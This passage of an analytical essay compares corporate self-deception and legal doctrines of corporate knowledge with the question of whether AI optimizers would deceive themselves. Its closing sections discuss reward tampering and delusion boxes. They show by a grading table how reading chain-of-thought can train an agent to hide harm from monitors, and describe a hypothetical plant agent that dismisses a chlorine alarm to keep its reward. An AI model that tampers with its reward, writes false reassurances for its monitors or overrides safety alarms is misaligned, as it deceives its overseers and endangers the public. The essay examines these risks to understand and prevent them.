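The average saving doesn't by itself show that insiders knew of the breach, because anyone who sells before a fall saves money. Two other findings are more suggestive. Sales were concentrated between about 65 and 48 days before the announcement. And chief information or technology officers, who would usually hear of a breach early, saved $105,780 on average, more than chief executives or finance chiefs. But a few very large sales could have produced that average, and Lin and his colleagues stress that their results don't establish what any particular seller intended.

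Researchers usually don't know when an insider learned the bad news. The Star Tribune describes a study that partly solves this by focusing on trades around the date of the auditor's report, when the auditor has briefed managers and directors but the company hasn't yet published the results. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* uses the fact that American states passed breach disclosure laws at different times to test whether insiders' sales changed when a law took effect.

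### The cases nobody caught

Schrand and Zechman could study only companies the SEC had already accused. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated how many cases such samples miss. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, its former clients came under extra scrutiny, which made old frauds more likely to come out. Even assuming that this scrutiny exposed every fraud, the comparison with ordinary times implies that only about a third normally come to light. Dyck and colleagues estimate that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

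There is no reason to expect the two-thirds of cases that go undetected to resemble the ones that are caught. If the SEC catches 20% of planned frauds, because the perpetrators hide them carefully, and 50% of the cases that begin with optimism, the 13 planned frauds would stand for 65 and the other 36 cases for 72. Nearly half of all cases would then have been planned. If planned frauds are instead more flagrant, and the SEC catches 60% of them but only 30% of the rest, they would make up about 15% of the total. Both sets of figures are consistent with an overall detection rate of about a third, so the true share of planned frauds could be well above or well below the quarter that Schrand and Zechman found.

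The sample also leaves out optimists who were lucky. A manager who exaggerates slightly and then has an excellent year can cover the gap without anyone finding out. Omitting these cases probably makes optimism look more dangerous than it is, and means that nobody knows how many managers began with similar exaggerations.

Even if optimism explains most cases, planned fraud could account for most of the losses. *Fraud Power Laws* reports that the largest 20% of detected misstatements account for 92% of the total amount, and the presence of Enron among them suggests that planned frauds are concentrated there.

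The housing study avoids part of this problem, because Cheng and his colleagues drew their sample from a conference list, not from lawsuits. But they chose the mortgage business because it had ended in disaster, and a study of one industry in one bubble can't show how often insiders believe in what they sell.

### A test on physical harm

None of these studies measures whether people believed they were hurting anyone. A manager can be too hopeful about next year's profits and still be realistic about what his factory is putting in the river. Kutter's dissertation offers some evidence for treating these beliefs separately. Using enforcement records from more than 50 federal agencies, Kutter found that companies with more able chief executives committed more labor, environmental and other non-financial offenses, but no more financial ones. So a finding about accounting may not carry over to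 pollution or unsafe products.

Research on dangerous medical devices deals more directly with physical harm. The Illinois News Bureau reports on a study linking chief executives' shareholdings to recalls. One of the researchers suggested that boards look harder at recall decisions when executives own a lot of stock or receive much of their pay in options. This is evidence about incentives, and it doesn't show what executives believed. An executive with a large stake might delay a recall because he knows what it will cost him, or because his stake has led him to believe that the defect is minor.

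Share sales wouldn't settle whether insiders believed their own story, because they reflect what insiders expect the share price to do. DuPont's executives in 1984 had little reason to sell even if they expected people near the plant to fall ill, since the large settlement was more than thirty years away. An executive who was sure his product was safe might still sell if he expected a newspaper to claim otherwise.

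A better test would check whether insiders exposed themselves and their families to the hazard. Researchers could find out whether the heater company's engineers put its heaters in their own homes, or whether managers at a chemical plant bought houses that drew on the local water. They would need to know when a warning reached each person, much as tests of share trades use the date of the auditor's briefing. They would also need a comparison group, such as engineers of similar age and income at a firm that makes something else, because well-paid people avoid living near chemical plants for other reasons too.

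Finding enough people would be difficult. If 10% of the comparison engineers avoided the heater and 20% of the informed ones did, researchers would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Few companies show an alarming test report to 200 people, so a study would have to combine many products. It should include products that raised alarms but turned out to be safe, or it would have the same weakness as the studies of companies that the SEC had accused.

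Even this would separate only people who believed in the danger from people who didn't. Identifying the willfully blind would require records of what each person could have learned but chose not to. For example, a company's computer logs might show that managers opened reports with reassuring titles and left the worrying ones unread. To separate motivated disbelief from honest error, researchers would also need to know how the same managers judged similar evidence about a competitor's product. Companies rarely give such records to outsiders unless a court or regulator forces them to, and by then the company is usually in trouble.

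## Whose knowledge counts as the company's, and how to prevent each kind of failure

A company can know or suspect things only through the people who work for it, so even with perfect records of what every employee believed, a court would still have to decide which of those beliefs count as the company's. If one technician knows that the heater valve sticks and 5,000 colleagues don't, it isn't obvious whether the company knows.

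### One employee is enough

In 1909 the US Supreme Court held that courts may charge a company with the knowledge and purposes of agents who act within their authority. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, a law review article, traces the present federal doctrine to that decision. The rule covers even junior employees. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, cite cases in which firms were liable for crimes by clerks and truck drivers, even when the employee was disobeying instructions. The employee must usually have intended to benefit the firm.

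Under this rule, the heater company knows about the valve if the technician learned about it at work. A company's conviction for a knowing crime may therefore be very weak evidence that the people in charge knew.

The rule doesn't cover knowledge that is split between people. Suppose a technician knows that valves that use a certain spring will stick after 1,000 hours, and a buyer in another city knows that the supplier switched to that spring in March. The technician thinks nobody uses the spring, and the buyer thinks the springs are interchangeable. Together they know enough to predict the fires, but neither is worried.

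### Adding up what employees know

The leading case on split knowledge is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for part of New England. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller several checks, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in cash in a single bundle. The bank filed no reports until 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

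The trial judge told jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. Under this theory, called collective knowledge, if three employees each knew one part of the reporting rule, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that the instruction allowed the jury to convict a company merely for poor internal communications. The appeals judges upheld it, because large companies divide up their work and could otherwise plead innocence whenever no single person had combined what different employees knew.

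Collective knowledge wasn't enough to convict the bank, because the crime also required willfulness. Jurors had to find either that an employee had willfully failed to file or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference." The judge told them to assess indifference by looking at how hard the bank had tried to teach its staff the rules and check that they followed them. So the court combined the facts that different employees knew, but it didn't combine several innocent states of mind into a guilty one.

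*The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* presents the case as an example of managers dividing up work so that no one sees the whole crime, but a former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer." Other employees speculated that he was a bookie. The jury acquitted the head teller and a colleague of aiding the offense, so we can't tell whether jurors thought one person knew or several people each knew part of it.

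Judges have been wary of the theory since then. Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that it appears only sporadically in the case law. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., overturned a False Claims Act verdict against the contractor Science Applications International Corporation because the trial judge had let jurors add together what its employees knew. The appeals judges thought this would punish a company for "loose constructive knowledge" even if nobody there had known, or recklessly disregarded, that its claims were false.

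Their reluctance is understandable, because the sum of what employees know grows with the number of employees, and a company with 200,000 staff would count as knowing countless things that nobody could have connected. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis criticizes the law for applying the same doctrine to companies of every size and industry.

### When nobody looked away

Prosecutors might try willful blindness instead, but since *Global-Tech* they have had to show that someone strongly suspected the truth and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A company that drifted into harm may have no such person. The technician and the buyer had no suspicions, and the engineers who signed the waivers did not avoid the facts, because they measured every valve and filed every result.

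Even deliberate concealment may not count as willful blindness. The General Motors engineer who left the ignition switch's part number unchanged knew what he had approved, and the investigators he confused weren't avoiding the truth. A court could find willful blindness in such a company only by combining one person's suspicion with another person's act of concealment, which is a bigger step than combining two facts. "Flagrant organizational indifference" fits these cases better because it concerns how the company ran itself, but that instruction predates *Global-Tech* by 24 years, and it isn't clear how the two relate.

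### Britain's wider net

English courts long had a much narrower rule than American ones. A company was guilty only if its "directing mind and will" was guilty. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a shop had advertised washing powder at a reduced price and then run out of the cheaper packs. The judges held that the manager, who had failed to check, was not part of Tesco's directing mind, so the company could blame him. According to *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, the test in practice covered only board members. A company could therefore reduce its risk of conviction by growing and delegating more.

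Parliament got around this rule in two ways. First, it created offenses that don't depend on what the company knew. A company commits an offense if it fails to prevent bribery (since 2011), the facilitation of tax evasion (since 2017) or fraud (since September 2025) by people acting for it, unless it had adequate or reasonable procedures to stop them. The fraud offense covers only large organizations. Mondaq's *One Year On* (2026) reports limited enforcement of the fraud offense in its first year but warns that complex fraud cases take a long time.

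Parliament also widened the group of people whose crimes count as the company's, first for economic crimes in a 2023 law and then for every offense in section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since June 29, 2026. A company is now guilty if a senior manager commits a crime while acting within his or her actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, all or a substantial part of the organization. Slaughter and May think this could include regional managers and heads of divisions. The company doesn't have to benefit, and good procedures are no defense. Travers Smith's *Crisis Management and Investigations Circular* (2026) warns construction, energy and transport companies that prosecutors could use section 250 for gross negligence manslaughter. As of May 2026, prosecutors hadn't brought any case under the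 2023 law.

Section 250 would probably apply to the head of the heater division if ignoring the valve was a crime. It wouldn't apply to the company that employed the technician and the buyer, because a prosecutor must still prove that one senior manager committed the whole offense.

The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 comes closest to dealing with drift. It applies when a gross breach of an organization's duty of care causes a death, and the way senior management ran its activities was a substantial part of that breach. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone knew of the danger. Jurors may consider attitudes and accepted practices that encouraged a safety failure or led people to tolerate it, which is very close to Vaughan's normalization of deviance.

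### What directors have to watch

Directors can also be liable for what they failed to find out. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts let shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf. *In re Caremark* (1996) arose after a health care company paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reasonable system for informing them. Delaware's Supreme Court later adopted this duty. Directors breach it if they utterly fail to set up any such system, or set one up and consciously fail to oversee it.

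For years shareholders almost never won these cases. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave them more hope. Three people had died after eating Blue Bell Creameries ice cream contaminated with listeria. According to the complaint, managers had received several warnings about the plants, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report to the board about it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream. In 2021 a Delaware judge let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors after two crashes of its 737 MAX.

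This duty works against structural secrecy, because directors can't excuse themselves by saying that nobody told them. It is much weaker when a reporting system exists but filters out bad news. In 2015 a Delaware judge dismissed the shareholders' suit over GM's ignition switches because they argued that the board should have had a better reporting system, not that it had none. NASA would easily have met the duty, since it held a four-level review before every launch.

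### Whether the explanation changes the remedy

An economist might doubt that these distinctions matter. Under strict liability, companies would have to pay for all the harm they caused, regardless of fault or what they knew, so each would have reason to find out what was going wrong and fix it. Arlen and Kraakman favor this rule for most preventive measures because a company knows its own business better than a court does and can choose the cheapest fix. Strict liability also removes the legal reward for ignorance, as in the earlier testing example.

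But the effect of strict liability depends on what managers expect to pay. If the heater company had to pay for all 20 fires, the bill would be $3 million, and a calculating manager would buy the $800,000 valve. Managers who have talked themselves into expecting only five fires expect a bill of $750,000, so they keep the cheap valve. The waiver engineers expect no fires. They would eventually learn otherwise from the bills, but only after people's homes had burned down.

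### Penalties that discourage looking

Strict liability can also discourage companies from policing themselves. Arlen (1994) argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* that a firm investigating its employees may deter some crimes but makes the government more likely to learn of the rest.

Suppose employees at a chemical company illegally dump waste ten times a year, each time doing $500,000 of damage. The state detects one case in ten, so it sets the penalty at $5 million to make up for the cases it misses. A monitoring program would cost $200,000 a year and cut the dumping to six times a year, but its records would raise the chance of detection to 30%.

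| | No monitoring | Monitoring, same penalty | Monitoring, reduced penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal dumps a year | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Chance of detection | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Penalty for each detected case | $5 million | $5 million | $1.67 million |
| Expected cost to the company, including monitoring | $5.0 million | $9.2 million | $3.2 million |
| Damage to the public | $5.0 million | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |

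With the penalty fixed, monitoring nearly doubles the company's costs, although it would save the public $2 million a year. If monitoring triples the chance of detection, it must cut violations by more than two-thirds to pay for itself. Unlike the problem in the testing example, this one arises even if courts punish ignorance and knowledge equally. Hamdani and Klement make a related argument that the threat of destroying an entire professional firm, such as an accounting firm, might weaken its incentive to monitor.

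Arlen's own reply, developed with Kraakman, is to vary the penalty. In the example, a company that monitors, investigates and reports pays $1.67 million, which is the damage divided by the new, higher chance of detection. A company that doesn't still faces $5 million. In the Corporate Crime Reporter interview *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, Arlen explains that a firm that did everything right would escape criminal liability but still pay civil penalties. Without them, the company could ignore the harm that remains.

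Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, thinks American prosecutors offer leniency but neglect the high penalties that should accompany it. He calls the system "more carrots than sticks," with generous credit for compliance programs that have already failed. Between 2001 and 2012, fines on public companies averaged 0.04% of their market value. The bank Standard Chartered gained an estimated $7 billion from hiding transactions with Iranian clients and paid $674 million. Coffee also cites an estimate, based on several multinationals' internal records, that each logs at least two cases of misconduct a week. He infers that compliance programs miss a lot, but the companies recorded these cases themselves, so the estimate is better evidence that they find misconduct and don't report it.

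He proposes keeping corporate liability but giving leniency only for things prosecutors can verify, such as turning the company in and naming everybody involved. This seems right, because otherwise a company can buy a compliance program just to have a document to show a court, much as Pentalpha did with its patent search.

There is decent evidence that rewarding confession works. One example is the flood of late reports that chemical companies sent the EPA in 1991. In 1993 the Justice Department promised not to prosecute the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess. Nathan Miller estimated in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) that the policy reduced the rate at which cartels formed by 59% and raised the rate of detection by 62%. These figures come from a model of behavior that nobody could observe directly. Cartel members also have a reason to hurry that a company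 polluting a river alone does not, since another member may confess first.

An employee could take the rival's place. Law360's *SFO Opens Direct Line To Speed Corporate Self-Reporting* reports that the British government will press ahead with plans to pay whistleblowers. Mondaq's *The SFO Publishes Its 2025-26 Annual Report* (2026) describes guidance from Britain's Serious Fraud Office under which companies that report themselves and cooperate fully can normally negotiate a deferred prosecution agreement. Such an agreement suspends the charges in return for payment and other conditions. But Parliament didn't extend these agreements to most of the crimes that section 250 now covers. If a company discovers that a senior manager has committed one of those crimes, it can't use a procedures defense or negotiate such an agreement, which is close to the situation that worried Arlen.

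### Remedies for each kind of failure

The obvious remedy for **knowing indifference** is a larger expected penalty, but governments have rarely imposed one large enough to test the idea. Coffee calculates that if BNP Paribas had a 50% chance of being caught, it would have needed to pay nearly seven times its record $8.9 billion penalty to make its offense unprofitable. He concedes that penalties that large could bankrupt companies and hurt innocent employees, so he suggests restricting executives' bonuses and stock options after a conviction to make managers bear some of the cost. The size of workplace fines made little difference, which is a reason to doubt that larger penalties alone would work.

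Penalties that depend on knowledge can make **willful blindness** worse. It is safer to require tests or send an inspector, so that the company doesn't decide whether to look. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson found that California workplaces that regulators had picked at random for inspection had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than similar workplaces that regulators hadn't inspected. The study shows that it helped to have someone else look, but not that managers had been avoiding the information. A duty to test also has to specify the test, or a company can choose one that is too short to find the problem.

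**Motivated disbelief** calls for judges with no stake in the answer and standards set before the evidence arrives. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested the use of outside judges in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories. The assigned auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew their readings might be rechecked. They reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Some of the original auditors were probably lying, and others may have been giving their clients the benefit of the doubt, but the reform didn't depend on knowing which were which.

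The best evidence on setting standards in advance comes from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large heart disease trials funded by the American government. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome before starting, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed too, and new treatments may have had to compete with better existing care, but the drop is large enough to suggest that researchers had been choosing among outcomes after seeing the data. A heater company could similarly write down, before the first winter, how many fire reports would lead it to stop sales.

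The usual proposal for preventing **drift** is a safety authority that doesn't answer to the people responsible for the schedule. After the Columbia accident, the investigating board told NASA to create an independent body to control technical requirements and every waiver of them. NASA then flew 22 more shuttle missions without losing a crew. Even if the risk had stayed at one in 100 per mission, there was an 80% chance that all 22 crews would survive, so the record is weak evidence that the risk had fallen.

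The U.S. Navy's submarines are better evidence. After the *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy started SUBSAFE, a program in which the managers responsible for cost and schedule can't waive safety requirements on their own. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then it has lost only the *Scorpion*, in 1968, which had not been certified under the program. Submarines also became much better in other ways, so SUBSAFE doesn't account for all of the drop in losses.

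An outside authority can also gradually relax its oversight. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the 737 MAX's safety certification to Boeing's own employees, an arrangement that had grown over years of safe flying.

Companies usually have more than one of these problems, and the largest review of the evidence suggests using several remedies at once. In *What Works?* (2016), Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues combined studies of efforts to deter corporate crime. They found that punishment alone had inconsistent effects and that combining inspection, education and sanctions worked best. This approach also suits a regulator who can't tell whether managers are lying, avoiding the facts or sincerely mistaken.

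## Would an AI optimizer deceive itself? The arguments

Managers have careers, consciences and lawyers, so a regulator who can't tell whether they are lying or mistaken at least knows what might tempt them. An AI system that pursues an objective has none of these, at least in the same form, so some people expect it to recognize the harm it does more clearly than any company has. Others think its training will teach it the same excuses that managers make.

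The comparison between companies and AI usually comes up in a different dispute, over whether AI will take control of the world. The usual case for worry is that advanced AI systems will pursue goals, that those goals will probably conflict badly with human ones because nobody knows how to specify them well, and that systems that are capable enough will get their way. In her essay for AI Impacts, Katja Grace rewrote the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI" and found that nearly all of it still applied. Since few people expect companies to destroy the world, she thought the argument must leave something out. Perhaps companies are manageable because they are made of people, or aren't clever enough, or don't pursue any goal consistently. Anyone making the argument would then have to explain which of these safeguards matters and why AI would lack it.

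*Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* describes some people who draw the opposite lesson, calling companies misaligned superintelligences and concluding that society should control them much more tightly or even abolish them.

Most replies to the comparison are about power. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* objects that Grace chose the wrong organizations, since the American and Chinese governments are much more powerful than any company. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* says companies are superintelligent only in the limited sense that many people working together can do more than one. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI risk, gives examples of when this helps and when it doesn't. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, but in 2010 a company the size of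 Microsoft could have played the board game Go little better than its strongest player.

Arbital also argues that the separate interests of the people in a company hold it back. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the employees who took the legal risk would get only part of the benefit. Tobacco companies have done terrible things to outsiders, but their directors would balk at a plan that killed them too.

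These replies leave open what a company knows when it does harm. Grace's first suggestion, that companies are made of people, is relevant here. People inside a company may refuse to do something horrible or leak it to a reporter, but they also cancel tests, blame the customer and sign the sixth waiver. Without people, a company would lose some of the restraint and might also lose some of the self-deception.

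### The case that it would see clearly

Arbital notes that very few companies have set up internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time. It suggests that this may be because the forecasts often embarrass overconfident managers. An AI system would have no manager's pride to protect, and accurate forecasts would help it achieve whatever goals it had.

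Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost any sufficiently advanced system that pursues goals will try to behave like a rational economic agent and will guard against corruption of the part of itself that measures success, unless its designers take steps to prevent this. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that such systems will store their data in several places, check it for errors and try to detect attempts to deceive them. A chess robot and a trading program would both do this, because each would perform worse with a false picture of the world. Good's proof that free information never hurts a lone decision-maker supports the same conclusion.

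The human motives for denial also look weak in a machine. In Bénabou's model, people who care little about hope and dread face the facts whatever their colleagues do, and a machine may feel neither. A single system also wouldn't have to divide its knowledge among departments. According to Arbital, copies of an advanced AI can be expected to cooperate perfectly, while a company has to coordinate through committees, whose members may agree to a plan they don't intend to carry out (the "GM nod").

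If all this is right, when an AI system's objective ignored some harm, the system would cause that harm knowingly. A system told to maximize the heater company's profit would expect 20 fires, work out that the company would pay for three, and ship the cheap valve. It would be a purer amoral calculator than any company in the historical record, and a better test report wouldn't change its decision.

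But an objective gives a system reason to be accurate only about things that affect that objective. The heater system might estimate from old court records that three owners would win damages, and never work out what happened to the other 17. It wouldn't be avoiding that information, which would have no bearing on its objective. So even a perfect optimizer might do some harm without knowing. Unlike the division head, it would presumably work out the harm if somebody asked.

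Real systems may also not resemble Omohundro's. *AI prediction case study 5* points out that he cites people who want to improve themselves as evidence for his theory, so people who don't want to should count as evidence against it. Grace notes that exactly maximizing anything takes more computation than any physical system can do, so every real agent only approximates an optimizer. Some may be closer to a large collection of habits that work in familiar situations. Nothing would push such a system to notice or correct a bad habit of interpreting evidence.

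### An agent that can edit what it sees

Even a perfect optimizer may have a reason to corrupt its own information. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined an agent with unlimited computing power that receives all its information about the world through a device they called a delusion box. At each step the agent acts on the world and also writes a program for the box to run on the incoming information. The box changes nothing at first, but the agent can program it to show anything.

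Ring and Orseau considered four agents that wanted different things. One wants reward, which arrives along with its other information as a number between 0 and 1. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let P be how sure it is that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects from honest work. Its average reward is then

with the box: at least P × 1

without the box: at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1

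The second line favors honest work by assuming it earns a perfect reward whenever there is no box. Even so, using the box is better once P is greater than 1 ÷ (2 − r). If honest work earns 0.6 on average, the agent will start using the box by the time it is about 71% sure that the box exists.

An agent that wants to reach a goal and judges success by what it observes programs the box to show the shortest series of observations that would count as success. An agent that wants to predict what it will see next programs the box to show something easy to predict. An agent that wants knowledge is the only one that mostly leaves the box alone, because it can learn nothing from a program it wrote itself.

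This argument falls short of proving that machines would deceive themselves. The reward-seeker replaces only its reward and can still receive true information about everything else. It resembles Volkswagen's engineers, who knew what their cars emitted and arranged for the test to measure lower emissions. The goal-seeker and the predictor do blind themselves, and Ring and Orseau thought this made them more like human drug users. But each of these agents keeps a record of its own actions, including what it told the box to do, so it knows that what it sees is fake. That is closer to willful blindness than to motivated disbelief, because the agent has stopped looking at the world without coming to believe anything false about it.

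Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter or delete the agent's program, so an agent that used the box carelessly risked being deleted. In a simplified case, the best reward-seeker acts exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it collects full reward for as long as its program is intact. It would need accurate information about threats to itself but none about the work its designers gave it. They also showed that an agent that aims only to survive will stop exploring in some environments. If an action once got its program briefly deleted, it may never try that action again, so it can't find out whether the danger has passed.

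Other theorists have studied when an AI benefits from tampering with its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that stops driving because it has discovered a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to have arrived. The car has some reason to keep the signal accurate if it steers by the same signal that determines its reward, but not if the reward comes from a separate sensor. Similarly, managers who run a business from the same books they show the auditor need those books to be roughly right, but they can write anything in a second set kept for the auditor.

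*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if tampering yields more reward than an agent could ever get honestly, tampering is its best strategy, whatever it believes about the world. Such an agent has no need to deceive itself before tampering.

### Tying reward to belief

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way to remove the attraction of the box. Ring and Orseau's agents value what they observe. Hibbard would have an agent first infer a model of the world from its observations and actions, and then value the state of the world according to that model. If z is a possible state of the world, the value of a history h is

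value of h = sum over z of [probability of z given h] × [value of z]

He uses his dogs as an example. He can't see them but believes they are resting in the kitchen, and because he cares how they are, he has a reason to avoid anything that would stop him from knowing. An agent that cared this way about preventing heater fires would gain nothing by blocking the fire reports. It would know that it had blocked them, so an empty inbox would not change its estimate of the number of fires.

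Hibbard showed this with two examples but did not prove it for agents in general. The designers also have to describe what the agent should value before it has learned its model, and the description may match nothing in that model. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* develops the similar idea of rewarding an agent for what it believes. If the agent judges every possible future with its current model, it can't gain by planning to distort that model later through wishful thinking. The solution works only if the reward system interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent may find beliefs that the system wrongly rewards as success.

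*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves that, without some assumption about how a reward signal is corrupted, no agent can be sure of doing better than one that acts at random. It leaves open the case closest to self-deception, where the agent's information about its own situation is also corrupt.

All of these proposals keep an agent's beliefs separate from its wants, as textbook decision theory does. A language model usually uses one network for both, and reinforcement learning adjusts the whole network toward whatever earned reward. If a slightly optimistic reading of the evidence led to more reward, training would strengthen it without any part of the system deciding to be optimistic. Much of the disagreement about whether AI would deceive itself is over whether real systems keep beliefs and wants separate enough for the theory to apply.

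### The case that it would pick up the same habits

Developers first train a language model to predict human writing, which includes many excuses. Managers explain that the customer must have misused the product, and engineers explain why last year's result makes this year's acceptable. To predict such documents well, the model has to learn how the excuses work. When somebody then gives it a manager's job and a worrying report, its most likely response may be the one a manager would have written. Human writing also includes accident reports and cross-examinations that show what is wrong with these excuses, so the model has learned to criticize them too. The model is therefore able to rationalize, but we can't infer from this training whether it will.

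The later training probably matters more. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for finishing a task and nothing for stopping, and finishing some of the tasks does harm. The graders notice the harm one time in ten, and then they give the agent −5 instead of 1. Finishing a harmful task still earns 0.4 points on average, so training will favor it. Now suppose the graders also read the agent's chain of thought, and give the agent −5 whenever it wrote that a task was harmful and finished it anyway.

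| What the agent does with a harmful task | Graders check only the result | Graders also read the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 0 |
| Writes that it is harmful, then finishes | 0.4 | −5 |
| Writes that it is probably safe, then finishes | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In this example, the graders read the agent's reasoning to make it safer, but this teaches the agent to finish harmful tasks while writing that they are probably safe. The fix is for the graders to notice harm more often. If they caught it more than one time in six, stopping would earn the agent the most reward.

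The company with the defective product skipped its test for the same reason. This part of the argument doesn't depend on human weakness, because a perfectly rational optimizer would also avoid information it would be punished for having. The two sides therefore have less reason to disagree about willful blindness than about motivated disbelief.

It is harder to say whether the agent in the bottom row believes what it writes. If it works out the danger somewhere in its network and writes the reassurance for the graders, it is lying. If it decides what to do by reading its own reasoning, the reassurance functions as a belief, and calling it a lie seems wrong. The transcript would look the same either way, just as a company memo written for a lawyer's eyes reads the same whether or not its writer believed it. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning also puts the agent under the kind of pressure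 that von Hippel and Trivers blamed for human self-deception.

A system that doesn't care about harm has no use for an excuse, but developers train their models to avoid harm as well as to finish tasks. When the two goals conflict, a model can satisfy both by finding a reason to think the task is harmless. Safety training that only half works might therefore act like a decent engineer's conscience and produce more motivated disbelief than no safety training. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which motivated reasoning increased as reinforcement learning pulled models away from their written instructions.

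Developers also bring back the division of knowledge in the many systems where one agent hands out parts of a job to others and reads only their summaries. If a warning has to pass through three summaries, and each keeps it 80% of the time, it reaches the agent in charge about half the time. Arbital's perfectly cooperative copies would all want the same thing, as NASA's managers and engineers mostly did, but that wouldn't help a copy that had never received the warning.

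### Wrong only about when to stop

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) points out that an agent with an inaccurate model of the world has simpler problems than delusion. Hibbard's example is that he might shoot himself while drying his hair if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer. Training should remove mistakes like that, because they are easy to notice and harm the agent, but it has much less effect on mistakes that don't harm it. This is a reason to doubt the common assumption that more capable AI systems will make fewer mistakes, so that only those with bad goals will be dangerous.

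Suppose an agent makes 10,000 judgments during a long job, and 20 of them are about whether a warning means it should stop. It gets 99% of the other judgments right but only half of those 20.

overall accuracy = (9,980 × 0.99 + 20 × 0.5) ÷ 10,000 = 98.9%

An agent that was 99% accurate about everything would score 99.0%, making it indistinguishable from the lopsided agent on any general test of ability. But if each agent's mistakes are independent, the evenly accurate one has an 82% chance of getting all 20 warnings right, while the lopsided one has about one chance in a million.

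There is reason to expect agents to miss real dangers more often than they raise false alarms. An agent that sees danger where there is none keeps stopping, finishes little and earns little, and its developers soon hear complaints. If it misses a real danger, it finishes its work and usually nothing bad happens. The waiver engineers got the same kind of feedback from each winter without a fire.

Such an agent could cause a disaster by accident. For example, an agent that is excellent at diagnosing faults might run a water-treatment plant and be rewarded for keeping it running. When a sensor reports too much chlorine, shutting down would stop the reward, and the agent concludes that the sensor is broken. This is plausible, because sensors often do break. The agent's skill makes things worse, because a less capable agent would not have found a way around the alarm or a believable reason to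 distrust the sensor.

Which side is right affects what developers should do. If a harmful agent knows what it is doing, they need to change its objective, and they may be able to catch it by looking for signs of that knowledge in its reasoning or inside the network. An agent that has misread the evidence shows no such signs, and if asked whether the plant is safe, it would say yes without lying. Developers would have to not leave the decision to stop to the agent, which wants to finish, and would have to set the chlorine level that triggers a shutdown in advance of the run. Those remedies resemble the ones for managers who sincerely think users are at fault.

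### What an experiment should find

The two sides make different predictions about a capable agent that has evidence of danger and is rewarded for carrying on.

| What researchers change | If the agent sees clearly | If the agent deceives itself |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the warning affects its own task or somebody else's | It rates the danger the same | It rates the danger lower in its own task |
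| Whether it earns more for an accurate estimate of the danger | The estimate becomes accurate | The estimate stays too low |
| Whether it thinks anyone is reading its reasoning | It admits the danger in private | It makes the same excuses in private |
| How capable the model is | Any bias shrinks as models improve | The bias persists, and the excuses get better |

The first comparison, the competitor's heater again, also separates self-deception from plain error, because a model that is bad at judging chemical hazards should be equally bad whoever owns the plant. In the second comparison, researchers would have to ask for the estimate in a setting where the answer can't end the task. Otherwise an agent that knew the truth would still have a reason to lie.

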